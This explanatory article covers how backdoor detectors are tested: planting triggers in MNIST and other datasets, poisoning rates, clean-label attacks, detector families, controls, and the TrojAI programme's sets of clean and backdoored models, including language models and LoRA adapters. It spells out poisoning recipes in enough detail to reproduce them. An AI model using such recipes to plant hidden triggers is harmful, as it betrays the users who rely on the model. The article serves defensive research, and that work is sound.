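# How backdoor detectors are tested: constructed datasets, real-world data and comparisons with differential privacy

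## What a backdoor detector is asked to find

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour, planted by an attacker, that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data, but they can also edit a finished model's weights (the numbers set during training) or alter its architecture. Researchers have proposed many methods for detecting backdoors, nearly all with tests of their own design, and the tests are hard to compare. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and finds inconsistent set-ups, metrics and assumptions about what attacker and defender can do.

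The standard small example is a program that reads handwritten digits. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained one on MNIST, a public set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9. To the training images they added copies with one or more bright pixels in the bottom right corner, each labelled as the next digit, so that a marked 3 was labelled 4. That corner is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, so clean digits don't trigger the backdoor by accident. The resulting network gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of marked digits. It misread 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained only on the clean images, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary digits would see nothing wrong.

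Du, Jia and Song (2019) built a close variant in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, and it is the running example from here on. They randomly picked a share of the 60,000 training images, reversed four pixels in the bottom right corner of each, and changed its label from i to i+1, with 9 becoming 0.

### The terms of an attack

The trigger here is the four reversed pixels. A trigger should be rare in normal use, since a common one would harm the model's everyday performance and make its users suspicious. IARPA's *TrojAI*, the public page of a detection programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, makes this point and adds that a trigger may be an ordinary object. For example, a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues could carry a backdoor that makes it classify anyone wearing a certain military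 patch as a civilian.

The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present. In the running example, the model labels each marked digit as the next digit up, which Gu and colleagues call an all-to-all attack. They also tried a single-target attack, in which the model labels marked images of one digit as another specific digit, for all 90 possible pairs. An attacker who only wants to cause trouble can accept any wrong answer.

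The poisoning rate is the fraction of training examples that are altered. At a rate of 1%, 600 of the 60,000 digits are altered.

Two numbers then measure how well the attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy, which some papers call benign accuracy, is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Du and colleagues measured the success rate by putting the trigger on all 10,000 test images. The rate was 47.85% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 97.12% at 1% and 98.1% at 5%. Clean accuracy was about 99% for all three models, so it could not be used to tell which of them had a working backdoor.

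The running example is a dirty-label attack, in which the poisoned images have wrong labels. A person looking through the training set could in principle spot a 3 labelled as a 4. In a clean-label attack, the labels are correct. An attacker might add the corner pixels only to genuine sevens, hoping the model learns to treat the pixels as a sign of a seven. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes clean-label poisoning as a realistic threat and gives malware detection as an example. Anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but the label comes from antivirus signatures or other outside methods. The difference between the two attacks matters a good deal for detection, because many methods look for examples that don't match their labels.

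### Three detection questions

"Backdoor detection" covers three tasks, which differ in what the detector has to judge.

| Level | One test item | What counts as a positive | In the digit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | A training example with its label | An example that the attacker altered | Which 600 of the 60,000 training images carry the poison? |
| Input | An input arriving at a trained model | An input that contains the trigger | Does this incoming digit have the corner pixels? |
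| Model | A whole trained model | A model with a planted backdoor | Did someone backdoor this classifier? |

A detector at any of these levels normally gives each item a score, and whoever runs it picks a threshold beyond which an item is flagged. That choice depends on which kind of mistake they consider worse, so two people can run the same method with different thresholds and report quite different error rates.

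For sample-level detection, Du and colleagues score each image by its training loss, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the label in the training data. They treat images with unusually high loss as suspect.

That score is not available at the input level, because an input that arrives at run time has no label to compare with. STRIP, a widely used method, instead superimposes the incoming image on other images and measures the entropy, or spread, of the model's predictions. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, explains that this method assumes a trigger overrides the natural features of whatever it appears with. A blend of a clean 3 and a random digit should confuse the classifier, while a blend that contains a working trigger should keep producing the attacker's answer, so low entropy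 is the warning sign. An all-to-all backdoor fits this assumption less well than a single-target one, since the forced answer still depends on which digit the model sees.

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) formally defines the input-level goal as maximising the share of triggered inputs the detector flags plus the share of clean inputs it lets through. This sum gives the two error rates equal weight, whatever the proportion of triggered inputs. In service, nearly every input is clean, so a detector that flags only a small share of clean inputs can still raise more false alarms than correct ones.

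At the model level, the TrojAI programme asked contestants for the probability, from 0 to 1, that each model had a backdoor. Some methods also identify the attack's target. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) requires the defender to determine whether the model has a backdoor and, if so, which class the attacker poisoned.

Success at one level does not imply success at another. For example, the digit training set poisoned at a rate of 0.5% contains 300 altered images, and a sample-level test counts each one as a positive. But the backdoor works on fewer than half of triggered inputs, so anyone using the resulting model in a model-level test would first have to decide whether it counts as backdoored.

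### What the defender has to work with

How hard these tasks are depends on what the defender holds. Papers set this out in a threat model, a statement of what attacker and defender can see and do. The usual possessions are:

- the training data, though without knowing which examples are bad
- the model's weights, and with them its activations, the values that its neurons take on a given input
- query access only, where the defender sends inputs and sees the final answer, or sometimes the numerical scores behind it
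- a set of trusted clean examples, which Abad and colleagues describe as a standard assumption in the literature
- reference models, meaning either the clean original from which a suspect model descends or a collection of models already labelled clean or backdoored

Authors tend to describe a defender's access with three terms. A white-box defender has full access to the data and model, a black-box defender can only send queries, and a grey-box defender has something in between. These terms are imprecise. *STEP* (2026), a paper on audio backdoors, defines white-box defences as those with access to both training data and model internals, but its white-box category includes methods that need only the internals, which fit its own definition of grey-box. The defender in *Head Random Probing* has no data and cannot see the parameters, but can query the model's final classification layer directly,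 which an ordinary user of an online service could not do.

The black-box restriction sometimes comes from the detection method more than from the defender's situation. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes a defender who has downloaded a language model from a public repository and can only send it prompts, although anyone who has downloaded a model also has its weights. Such a defender lacks the training data, any knowledge of the trigger and perhaps the skill to inspect the weights. For someone reading a published test, a list of everything the detector used is more informative than the label "black-box" or "white-box".

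Reference models show most clearly how much a defender's access can change a result. Suppose that every suspect model in a test began as a copy of one public model, which an attacker or an honest developer then fine-tuned (trained a little further). A defender who has the public original can subtract its weights from the suspect's and examine the difference. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) did this with TrojAI models. Subtraction only shifts the origin, so in theory it cannot make clean and backdoored models easier to separate with a linear boundary, but in the paper's experiments it gave a more robust classifier. If the developers had instead trained each model from different random starting weights, the clean models would differ widely from one another and there would be no original to subtract.

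Reese and colleagues report that fine-tuning from a single source made detection significantly easier for weight-based methods, whereas methods that search for the trigger did better on models trained from scratch. A weight-based detector may therefore beat a trigger search on the fine-tuned models and lose to it on those trained from scratch. If one detector scores 95% with the reference model and another scores 80% without it (the figures are invented, but the situation is common), the scores do not show which detector is better. A fair comparison requires running both on the same models with the same access.

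### The main families of detectors

Most of the detectors in the tests that follow draw on one of four ideas.

Loss-based methods look for training examples that the model fits badly. A 3 labelled as a 4 contradicts thousands of ordinary threes, so its loss should be high, at least until the model learns to associate the corner pixels with the label 4. The loss then falls and becomes less useful for detection. According to *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025), Anti-Backdoor Learning uses the loss to isolate suspect examples during training and then makes the model unlearn them.

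Clustering methods group inputs by the activations they produce inside the network. In a backdoored traffic-sign recognition network, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that activated if and only if the trigger was present. If a digit classifier has such neurons, the activations for images labelled 4 should form two clusters, one for real fours and one for threes that carry the trigger.

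In trigger inversion, the detector searches for an input change that forces the model to give one particular output. It repeats the search for each class and treats an unusually easy change as the sign of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse is the best-known early method of this kind. The basic search doesn't suit the running example, because the backdoor's corner pixels turn only sixes, not every digit, into 7s. The detector has to search over pairs of classes instead. Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew, but also computationally expensive.

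Weight analysis does not require running the model. It computes statistics of the weights and usually passes them to a classifier trained on models labelled clean or backdoored. It is fast, but it needs those labelled models, and Reese and colleagues found that it performed much worse on large architectures.

### Detection, removal and the answer key

Removing a backdoor is a different task from detecting one and needs its own test. A removal method takes a model that may or may not have a backdoor and returns a changed one. Fine-Pruning, for instance, deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean data (*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, 2026). TrojAI scored removal by fidelity, which is the fractional drop in attack success rate multiplied by the fraction of clean accuracy retained. If a method cut the success rate on the digits from 97% to 9.7% and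 clean accuracy from 99% to 95%, its fidelity would be 0.90 × 0.96, or about 0.86.

That number doesn't measure whether the method can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. A removal method may treat every model alike and make clean models less accurate. A detector doesn't change the model, and its typical failure is missing a backdoor. Some papers report both kinds of result. Du and colleagues, for example, train with differential privacy, which limits how far any one training record can change the model, and report detection scores and attack success rates for the same models. A lower attack success rate helps whoever uses the model, but it isn't evidence of detection.

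Scoring a detector requires knowing which images are poisoned. In the digit example, Du and colleagues could keep a list because they altered the images themselves. A company that collects a million images from the web has no such list. If a detector flags 500 of them, staff can inspect those 500 and estimate how many are poisoned, although clean-label poison may pass their inspection. To find out how many poisoned images the detector missed, they would have to search the remaining 999,500 by some other means.

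For whole models, even an alarm can be hard to check. Reese and colleagues write that false positives were a problem throughout TrojAI, and that the detectors had often picked up ordinary misclassification. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an untampered model, look much like triggers from the outside, and models can also learn trigger-like weaknesses from their training data without any attacker. The test team tried to keep these cases apart by training models to be as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. It also recorded which models it had poisoned, so it could mark an alarm on a clean model as an error. Someone who gets the same alarm on a model from a public repository has no such record, and the cause could be a backdoor or bad training.

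## Building a dataset with known poison in it

An evaluator who plants the poison has a complete record of it. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose a clean dataset.
2. Choose the trigger, the source and target classes, the label policy (dirty or clean) and the poisoning rate.
3. Alter a random subset of the training examples and keep a list of them.
4. Train a model on the result.
5. Confirm that the backdoor works.
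6. Run the detector and compare what it flags with the list.

### The MNIST construction

Du and colleagues followed the all-to-all attack in BadNets, using four reversed corner pixels as the trigger. On the usual scale, where 0 is black and 255 is white, reversing changes a pixel's value from v to 255 − v, so black pixels become white. A poisoned image's label changes from i to (i + 1) modulo 10, so 0 becomes 1 and 9 becomes 0.

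A poisoning rate of 0.5% means 300 poisoned images, 1% means 600 and 5% means 3,000. The paper's differentially private runs train on batches of 200 images, so an average batch contains only one poisoned image at 0.5%, two at 1% and ten at 5%.

The evaluator needs two versions of the test set. The 10,000 clean images measure clean accuracy, and a copy in which every image has the trigger and the shifted label measures the attack success rate. Because every label shifts, a correct classification never counts as a success for the attacker. In an all-to-one attack with target 7, however, about 1,000 of the test images are already sevens, so a clean model would have an attack success rate of about 10%. The evaluator should leave those images out when calculating that rate.

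Du and colleagues altered the images in place, so their training set still has 60,000 images. Gu and colleagues instead added the altered copies to the full clean set. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), a paper on triggers made by warping an image, describes BadNets as replacing the clean images, so "following BadNets" could mean either method. Adding 600 copies makes a set of 60,600 images and lowers the poisoning rate only slightly, from 1% to 0.99%. But it also leaves each clean original in the set, identical to its altered copy except for four pixels and the label. A detector that looks for near-duplicates with different labels could find all of this poison, and it would do much worse against an attacker who submits only altered images.

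The list of altered items should record each image's position, its old and new labels, and the random seed that selected it. Shuffling the data afterwards also helps, because if the poisoned copies all sit at the end of the file, a method that processes the file in order may detect them by their position.

### What each choice makes easy or hard

MNIST is useful for debugging a test because it takes little compute and its images have dark corners that suit a patch trigger. It is less suitable for final results because it is less good at separating strong methods from weak ones. Abad and colleagues found that the choice among three common triggers had little effect on how defences performed on MNIST, but a decisive effect on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes.

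The trigger may be a patch, which changes only a few pixels. A blended trigger lays a faint pattern over the whole image. A sample-specific trigger differs from one image to the next, so the detector has no fixed pattern to look for. These three types do not run in order from easy to hard. In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences on images, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that most defences easily eliminated the BadNets patch, while a blended trigger remained difficult on all four datasets. Their scores measure how the model behaves after the defence.

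When the task is to find the poisoned images themselves, either the blended or the patch trigger can be easier to detect, so a result for one trigger on one dataset is weak evidence about any other combination. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared nine detectors, including their own, with both triggers at a poisoning rate of 1%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, seven of the nine caught more of the blended poison than of the patch poison. FLARE, a method that uses activations from several layers, caught 97.8% of the blended images and 7% of the patched ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, FLARE caught 0.1% of the blended images and all of the patched ones.

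The mapping from source to target classes determines which classes the poisoned images end up in. The table shows this for 600 poisoned images, assuming about 6,000 training images per digit.

| Mapping | Example | Where the 600 images end up |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | Each digit becomes the next | About 60 under each label, or 1% of each |
| All-to-one | Any other digit becomes 7 | All under the label 7, about 9% of that label |
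| One-to-one | 3 becomes 8 | All under the label 8, about 9% of that label |

A clustering method that examines one label at a time has 600 poisoned examples to detect in an all-to-one attack but only 60 per label in an all-to-all attack. All-to-all poison is also hard for methods that search for a single odd class. The detector in *SCR* measures how far each class departs from the median class and inspects only those that stand out. In the running example, all ten labels contain roughly the same amount of poison, so perhaps none would stand out. Yang and colleagues limit their claims to attacks with a single target and leave the others to future work. A one-to-one attack can poison at most about 10% of the training set, because MNIST has only about 6,000 threes to alter.

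The running example uses dirty labels, which make detection easier for any method that relies on loss. Du and colleagues define an outlier as an example whose loss under the best possible model is well above average. A 3 labelled 4 fits this definition, but a genuine 7 with four altered pixels and the label 7 probably doesn't, because a good model still classifies it as a 7.

Clean-label attacks limit the poisoning rate. An attacker who wants the model to answer 7 and may not change labels can only alter images that are already sevens. With K classes of equal size, the rate cannot exceed 1/K of the dataset. That is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100, where each class has 500 of the 50,000 images. Because of this limit, Abad and colleagues could not test Narcissus, a clean-label attack, at every rate they used for other attacks. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, even a fully poisoned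 class fell short of their lowest rate, 0.5%.

A poisoning rate given only as a share of the whole dataset can therefore mislead. Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of CIFAR-100 with a clean-label attack called BAAT, but that was 10% of the target class. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with another clean-label attack, COMBAT, and that was half of the target class. They report both rates for every clean-label attack, and other papers should do the same.

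For dirty-label attacks, the evaluator can freely choose the poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues chose 1% and 5% because they were the most common in the papers they reviewed, and added 0.5% and 20% as extremes. Evaluators need to test several rates because difficulty doesn't always rise or fall steadily with the rate. Wu and colleagues found that methods that filter out suspect examples generally left a stronger backdoor as the poisoning rate rose, presumably because they missed more poison. With methods that fine-tune the model on clean data, the attack success rate first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply.

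Some attacks also plant cover samples, which have the trigger or something close to it but keep their correct labels. The answer key has to list these as a separate category. In one of Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, 2% of the images (1,000) were poisoned and 3% (1,500) were covers. A detector that flagged all 2,500 and nothing else would have a precision of 40% if covers count as clean, and 100% if they count as poison. Either choice is defensible, but the evaluator has to make it before seeing the results.

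### Confirming that the attack worked

Poison in the data doesn't guarantee a backdoor in the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) gives a clear case. LoRA adapters are small sets of extra weights that modify a language model, and the experiment compared six of them, trained with 0, 5, 15, 20, 25 and 50 poisoned examples. The detector tried 21 phrases on each adapter. Its highest score was 0.02 for the clean adapter, 0.02 for the one with five poisoned examples, and 1.00 for those with 25 and 50. The five examples had not produced a working backdoor, so "clean" was the right verdict on that adapter. An evaluator who went by the training data alone would have marked it as a miss. (The 21 phrases included the real trigger, so the experiment does not show that the detector could have found the trigger unaided.)

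In a sample-level test, the same five examples still count as poison, and the owner of the data would presumably want them removed. But a failure to detect them means something different, because many detectors look for traces that a learned backdoor leaves in a model, and a model that hasn't learned the backdoor may contain no such traces. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the preliminary model their detector trains on the suspect data has already learned the trigger.

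Yang and colleagues kept only attacks with a success rate above 80%. Under that rule, the running example would pass at 1% and 5% but fail at 0.5%, where the trigger works on fewer than half of the images. The rule makes failures easier to interpret, but it also excludes three of the four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. That leaves nine of the paper's twelve attacks on those datasets, with BAAT as the only clean-label one. It seems better to report weak attacks separately than to drop them.

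To interpret a high success rate, researchers need a baseline from running the same triggered images through a clean model. Gu and colleagues did this for a traffic-sign detector, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The clean network correctly identified 90% of ordinary signs and 82% of signs with the square. Any wrong answer counted as a success in that attack, so the clean network would have scored 18% without a backdoor. The backdoored network got only 1.3% of the marked signs right, so the attack clearly worked, but without the baseline a weaker attack could have looked more successful than it was.

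The evaluator should also record the training settings. Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size in some of their MNIST attacks to get training to converge. That is fair because their attacker controls the training. Du and colleagues, however, consider a company that collects data from untrusted contributors and trains the model itself. An evaluator who adjusts the training until the model learns the backdoor is no longer testing that situation.

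### Controls

The simplest control is a run with no poison. A detector built to discard a fixed share of the data will do so even when the dataset is clean, and a test with poison in every run may not show how much harm this does. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, a detector called SAM-Beatrix had a false positive rate of 5.0% to 5.1% against every attack on every dataset. At that rate, it would discard about 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images if none were poisoned. Yang and colleagues' own detector flagged nothing in any of the three clean datasets. Abad and colleagues include a poisoning rate of zero in their experiments and recommend that every paper report how its defence affects results when there is no attack. They found that most papers don't discuss this.

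Harmless rare examples are a harder control to build, but without them a test can't show whether a detector finds backdoors specifically or flags anything unusual. For a separate experiment on outliers, Du and colleagues replaced between 0.1% and 10% of the MNIST training images with letters from A to J from the notMNIST collection. The letters were the items to find in that experiment, but they could serve as the harmless rare examples in a backdoor test. A detector that flagged all 600 poisoned digits and 600 letters would then have perfect recall but a precision of 50%.

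Letters have no correct label in a digit classifier, so two other decoys fit the running example better. One is a 3 with the label 4 and no trigger, which tests whether the detector only finds wrong labels. The other is a correctly labelled 3 with four white pixels in the opposite corner, which tests whether it reacts to any odd mark. Du and colleagues used neither in their poisoned MNIST set, where the only harmless oddities are MNIST's own untidy digits and labelling mistakes. They say their analysis also applies to finding wrong labels, so a score based on loss would probably flag the mislabelled 3. That may be useful for cleaning a dataset, but it wouldn't show that the method recognises a backdoor.

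Image processing can accidentally reveal which images are poisoned. Suppose an evaluator's script adds the trigger to some images and saves them as compressed files, while the clean images keep their original format. A detector could then separate the two groups perfectly by their compression marks, but it would fail against an attacker who used other software. Models can also learn such marks. Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained in the ordinary way on warped images had learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp, which made the backdoors easy to detect. Evaluators can avoid processing differences between the two groups by putting the clean images through the same steps without adding the trigger. Du and colleagues' construction changes only four pixel values, so this error is unlikely there.

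Constructed datasets also tend to have balanced classes, which real data rarely does. Lin and colleagues made nine of MNIST's ten digits rarer than the tenth and poisoned the rare ones with a BadNets trigger. When the common digit had twice as many images as each rare one, a clustering method caught 61.8% of the poison. At 100 times as many, it caught 31.5%. Another detector, SCALE-UP, still caught all the poison at 100 times but also flagged 84.3% of the clean images. At 200 times, both methods flagged almost nothing. Lin and colleagues used these results to support their own detector, which they designed for imbalanced data, so an independent repeat would be useful. The test is easy to add to any MNIST experiment.

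An evaluation needs repeated runs, even when the poisoned set contains hundreds of images. Wu and colleagues report that attack performance often fluctuates widely between repeats, because each repeat poisons a different random subset. They also tried choosing the images deliberately, for example those on which a clean model was least confident. The choice mattered at a poisoning rate of 1% but made little difference at 10%. The evaluator should therefore vary both the seed that selects the images and the seed that sets the model's starting weights, and publish the spread of results. Du and colleagues' table of backdoor results gives one figure for each setting and no spread. Yang and colleagues ran every test ten times but published only the averages, saying the variation was small. Repeats with a single trigger test only that trigger, so in some runs the evaluator should move the four corner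 pixels or replace them with another pattern.

Finally, the evaluator has to choose the detector's settings without using the knowledge of which images are poisoned. A threshold chosen because it best separated the 600 poisoned digits is no use to a company that doesn't know which images are poisoned, or whether any are. The evaluator can instead set the threshold using trusted clean images. Lin and colleagues score a clean calibration set and choose the threshold that gives the false alarm rate they will accept. Yang and colleagues do something similar with 30 clean images per class, but they made an exception for one competing detector, SPECTRE, and gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images. SPECTRE still caught an average of only 65.6% of the poison on CIFAR-100. If it had won, the comparison would have been hard to interpret because of this extra information.

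Abad and colleagues list biased choice of settings among the main faults in current evaluations. Tuning every detector on one trigger, freezing the settings, and reporting results only for the other triggers can limit this bias.

### Shared toolkits

Much of this work is repetitive, and small differences in code can change the results. BackdoorBench is the most extensive of the toolkits that try to standardise it. The 2024 version has code for 20 attacks and 32 defences. Given a poisoning rate, it picks the images to alter, inserts the trigger and changes the labels. The published runs cover rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% on four datasets and four model architectures, giving 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence. Users can download the poisoned training and test data and the trained model for a given combination, so they can test a new detector on the same poisoned data that others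 used.

Wu and colleagues report that an older toolkit, TrojanZoo, has 8 attacks and 14 defences. *BackdoorMBTI* (2024) goes beyond images and covers eleven datasets in three kinds of media. It also provides a standard way to include poor-quality data and wrong labels, which could add some of the harmless oddities that a poisoned MNIST set lacks.

Evaluators who use these toolkits still have to do much of the work themselves. All five of BackdoorBench's standard metrics describe how the model behaves after a defence, so anyone testing detection at the sample level has to compute true and false positive rates from the list of altered images. Its four datasets don't include MNIST, although users can add their own. Wu and colleagues also left out methods that were hard to implement or gave unstable results. That is understandable in a shared codebase, but it means the collection isn't a fair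 sample of the literature.

Researchers were still using different set-ups in 2025 and 2026. Abad and colleagues tested on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, while Yang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Between these two papers and BackdoorBench, CIFAR-100 is the only dataset common to all three, and BadNets, Blended and WaNet are the only common attacks. BackdoorBench classes WaNet as an attack in which the attacker controls the training, whereas Yang and colleagues run it with an attacker who can only tamper with the data. Detection rates on WaNet may therefore come from quite different tests, and the surest way to make them comparable is to publish the poisoned dataset with its list of altered images.

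## Building a test set of clean and backdoored models

A copy of MNIST with 600 poisoned images contains 600 positive cases for testing a sample-level detector, but the classifier trained on that copy is only one case for testing a model-level detector. Du and colleagues' three poisoning rates produce three backdoored classifiers, and a detector that catches 75% of such models would flag all three about four times in ten. To distinguish a 75% detection rate from a 90% one, an evaluator needs roughly 100 backdoored models, and about as many clean ones to measure false alarms.

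The models also have to differ from one another. A hundred digit classifiers with the same four corner pixels as their trigger mostly test one attack a hundred times. Varying the architecture, the data, the trigger and the training settings makes the test more informative, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings they could control in a February 2021 image-classification round of TrojAI allowed about 900 million different models, of which they analysed roughly 300. Even simple image classifiers took five to ten hours each to train on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so 300 of them took 1,500 to 3,000 hours of processor time.

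Across all rounds of the programme, the TrojAI test team built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. They range from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each round had its own task and models, and the team tried to make the rounds progressively harder.

### Public, test and holdout models

The team split the models in most rounds into training, test and holdout sets. It published the training models with their labels so that anyone could use them to develop a detector. It kept the test models on its own machines and used them to score submissions. It also withheld the holdout models and used them to check whether participants had tuned their detectors to the test set. The table gives the number of models in seven of the rounds.

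| Round | Task | Training | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment of a text | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment of a text | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 288 | 216 | 216 |
| August 2024 | Identifying the packing tool used on malware | 120 | 462 | 462 |
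| October 2024 | Following instructions (language models) | 11 | 136 | none |

Teams submitted their detectors as containers, single files that hold a program and all the software it needs, and never received the withheld models. The test system copied each container into a virtual machine with its own graphics processor and no network connection, ran it on the withheld models and posted the score on a public leaderboard. A separate server with a few public models and a short time limit let teams find crashes before they used up a real attempt.

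Sending out the test models and asking for answers would have been simpler. Reese and colleagues rejected this because a team could then examine difficult models by hand, and the test would measure the researchers' skill as well as the detector's performance. Close inspection could also reveal what kinds of triggers the test team used. But the sealed system made debugging harder. Researchers often write code expecting to watch it run, and a team whose detector crashed had to wait for the system's next cycles before it could read the error log.

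Containers don't always make it possible to rerun old detectors. When the test team tried detectors from earlier rounds on the models from September 2022, the detectors couldn't load the models because PyTorch, the software library used to save them, had changed in the meantime. An evaluator who wants to compare detectors across years should save each model in a format that older software can read, or at least record the library version.

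### What else can separate the two groups

A detector can score well by picking up any difference between the clean and the backdoored models, even one unrelated to the backdoor. The TrojAI team trained its models to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples. It also used at most four triggers per model, partly because more triggers might cause more ordinary mistakes.

Reese and colleagues found that the amount of resistance training clean models received was sometimes correlated with false alarms. Clean and backdoored models therefore need the same range of resistance training. If the backdoored models had more, a detector could separate the two groups by that difference alone.

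A model may also learn a simpler rule than the evaluator intended. In the one-to-one version of the digit attack, for example, the model is meant to classify a 3 with the corner pixels as an 8. If the only marked images in the training set are threes labelled 8, the model can learn that the corner pixels mean 8, whatever the digit. The backdoor then works on every class, but the evaluator has recorded it as working only on threes.

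The TrojAI team solved this with a kind of cover sample. They also put the trigger on images from other classes and left those labels correct. In the digit example, the training set would also include marked fives labelled 5 and marked sevens labelled 7. The mark alone no longer predicts an 8, so the model has to learn the combination of a 3 and the mark. The team used the same idea for triggers that work only in a certain place or colour, so a red polygon might cause a mistake while a blue one has no effect.

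These decoys are also useful in clean models. If only the backdoored models were trained on images with the corner pixels, a detector might respond to that difference in training data instead of to the hidden rule. To rule this out, the evaluator can train some of the clean classifiers on marked digits with correct labels.

### From scratch or from a common source

The TrojAI team trained its models from scratch whenever it had the resources, because backdoors are easier to find in the weights of models fine-tuned from the same public model. The object-detection rounds were among the first to start from public pre-trained models, and all the language-model rounds did so because training even a small language model from scratch would have taken too many resources.

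Reese and colleagues describe models trained from scratch as a harder and more realistic test than fine-tuned ones. The claim about difficulty is easier to accept than the claim about realism, because their own threat model includes an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads the result under a similar name. A user worried about this attack would need to inspect fine-tuned models. It seems best to build both kinds and report the results for each separately.

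If the backdoored models in a test set were made by fine-tuning, the clean models need fine-tuning too, from the same original model and for about as many steps. Otherwise a detector can get a perfect score just by detecting fine-tuning. Such a detector would also flag an honest developer's fine-tuned model as backdoored.

### Training length and accuracy

Reese and colleagues also studied which properties were more common in models that detectors misclassified. For each good detector, they fitted a decision tree that predicts from a model's settings whether the detector classifies it correctly, then calculated how much each setting contributed to the prediction.

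Detectors' accuracy sometimes differed widely between types of model. In the object-detection round of August 2022, detectors correctly judged 94% of the models trained for fewer than four epochs (passes through the training data) and 75% of those trained for longer. In the image-classification round of September 2022, they correctly judged 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of models with more. A test set made up mostly of briefly trained models with many classes would have made these detectors seem more accurate.

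The effects were too inconsistent to correct for afterwards. Less accurate backdoored models were harder to judge in February 2021, but more accurate ones were harder in September 2022. Reese and colleagues suggest that changes in the detectors or a better-balanced set of models may explain the reversal, but they could not test this directly because the older detectors would not run on the newer models.

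Balance matters even for settings that seem unimportant. The image rounds added simulated fog and rain to some pictures. In February 2021 the team had not controlled how often this happened, and low probabilities of fog and rain appeared to make detection harder. But the numbers of models with low and high probabilities were so unequal that Reese and colleagues warned against relying on the result. By September 2022 the team controlled both settings, and the pattern had reversed. Detectors correctly classified 86.7% of models with little or no fog and 83.9% of the rest.

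The labels can also be wrong. In the March 2021 round, some models labeled clean turned out to be poisoned. Teams also solved that round immediately, so Reese and colleagues left it out of their analysis. An evaluator can catch some such errors by running every trigger in the collection on every model labeled clean before the test begins.

### Overfitting to the leaderboard

Teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours, or about 60 times in a month. They learned a little about the withheld test models from each score, and could in principle keep the changes that raised it until the detector suited those models. The holdout set is meant to expose this, since a detector tuned through repeated submissions should do better on the test models than on the holdout models. A detector that has memorised the public models should do much better on them than on the test models.

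To find out what had happened, Reese and colleagues ran the detectors from the February 2021 round on all three sets. They scored the detectors by cross-entropy, the programme's main metric at the time, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily. Lower scores are better. A detector that gives every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor scores about 0.690, and a team had to score below 0.345 to meet the round's target.

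The submissions of one team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, show the overfitting clearly. Its first detector did poorly. The next three did very well on the public training models but poorly on both withheld sets. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the withheld ones, and it beat the round. The last submission from another team, TrinitySRITrojAI, also improved on the withheld models while getting worse on the public ones. The better detectors had an average cross-entropy of 0.326 for Perspecta-PurdueRutgers and 0.368 for TrinitySRITrojAI.

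There was some overfitting to the public models, but scores on the test models were not significantly better than on the holdout models, so there was no sign that teams had extracted useful information from the leaderboard. This is reassuring, but the evidence comes from one round and submissions by a few teams, including one that never came close to the target. In later experiments that combined several detectors, gains on the test models did not always carry over to the holdout models.

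A holdout set also can't expose a detector that depends on some peculiarity of the model collection. The holdout models came from the same collection as the test models, with the same kinds of images, triggers and training methods, so such a detector will do equally well on both. To check for this dependence, Reese and colleagues took three image-classification rounds with the same basic task (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and ran detectors from each round on models from the other two.

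Many detectors did badly outside their own round. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's August 2020 detectors did well on that round's models, transferred a little to December's and did poorly on February's. One of ARM-UCSD's December detectors did well on its own round and poorly on the other two. TrinitySRITrojAI's February detectors did not transfer well to the two earlier rounds. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers made the clearest progress, and by February it had detectors that did well on two of the rounds and reasonably well on the third. Because the team had by then worked on all three kinds of models, this result is little evidence of how well its detectors would work on a fourth kind.

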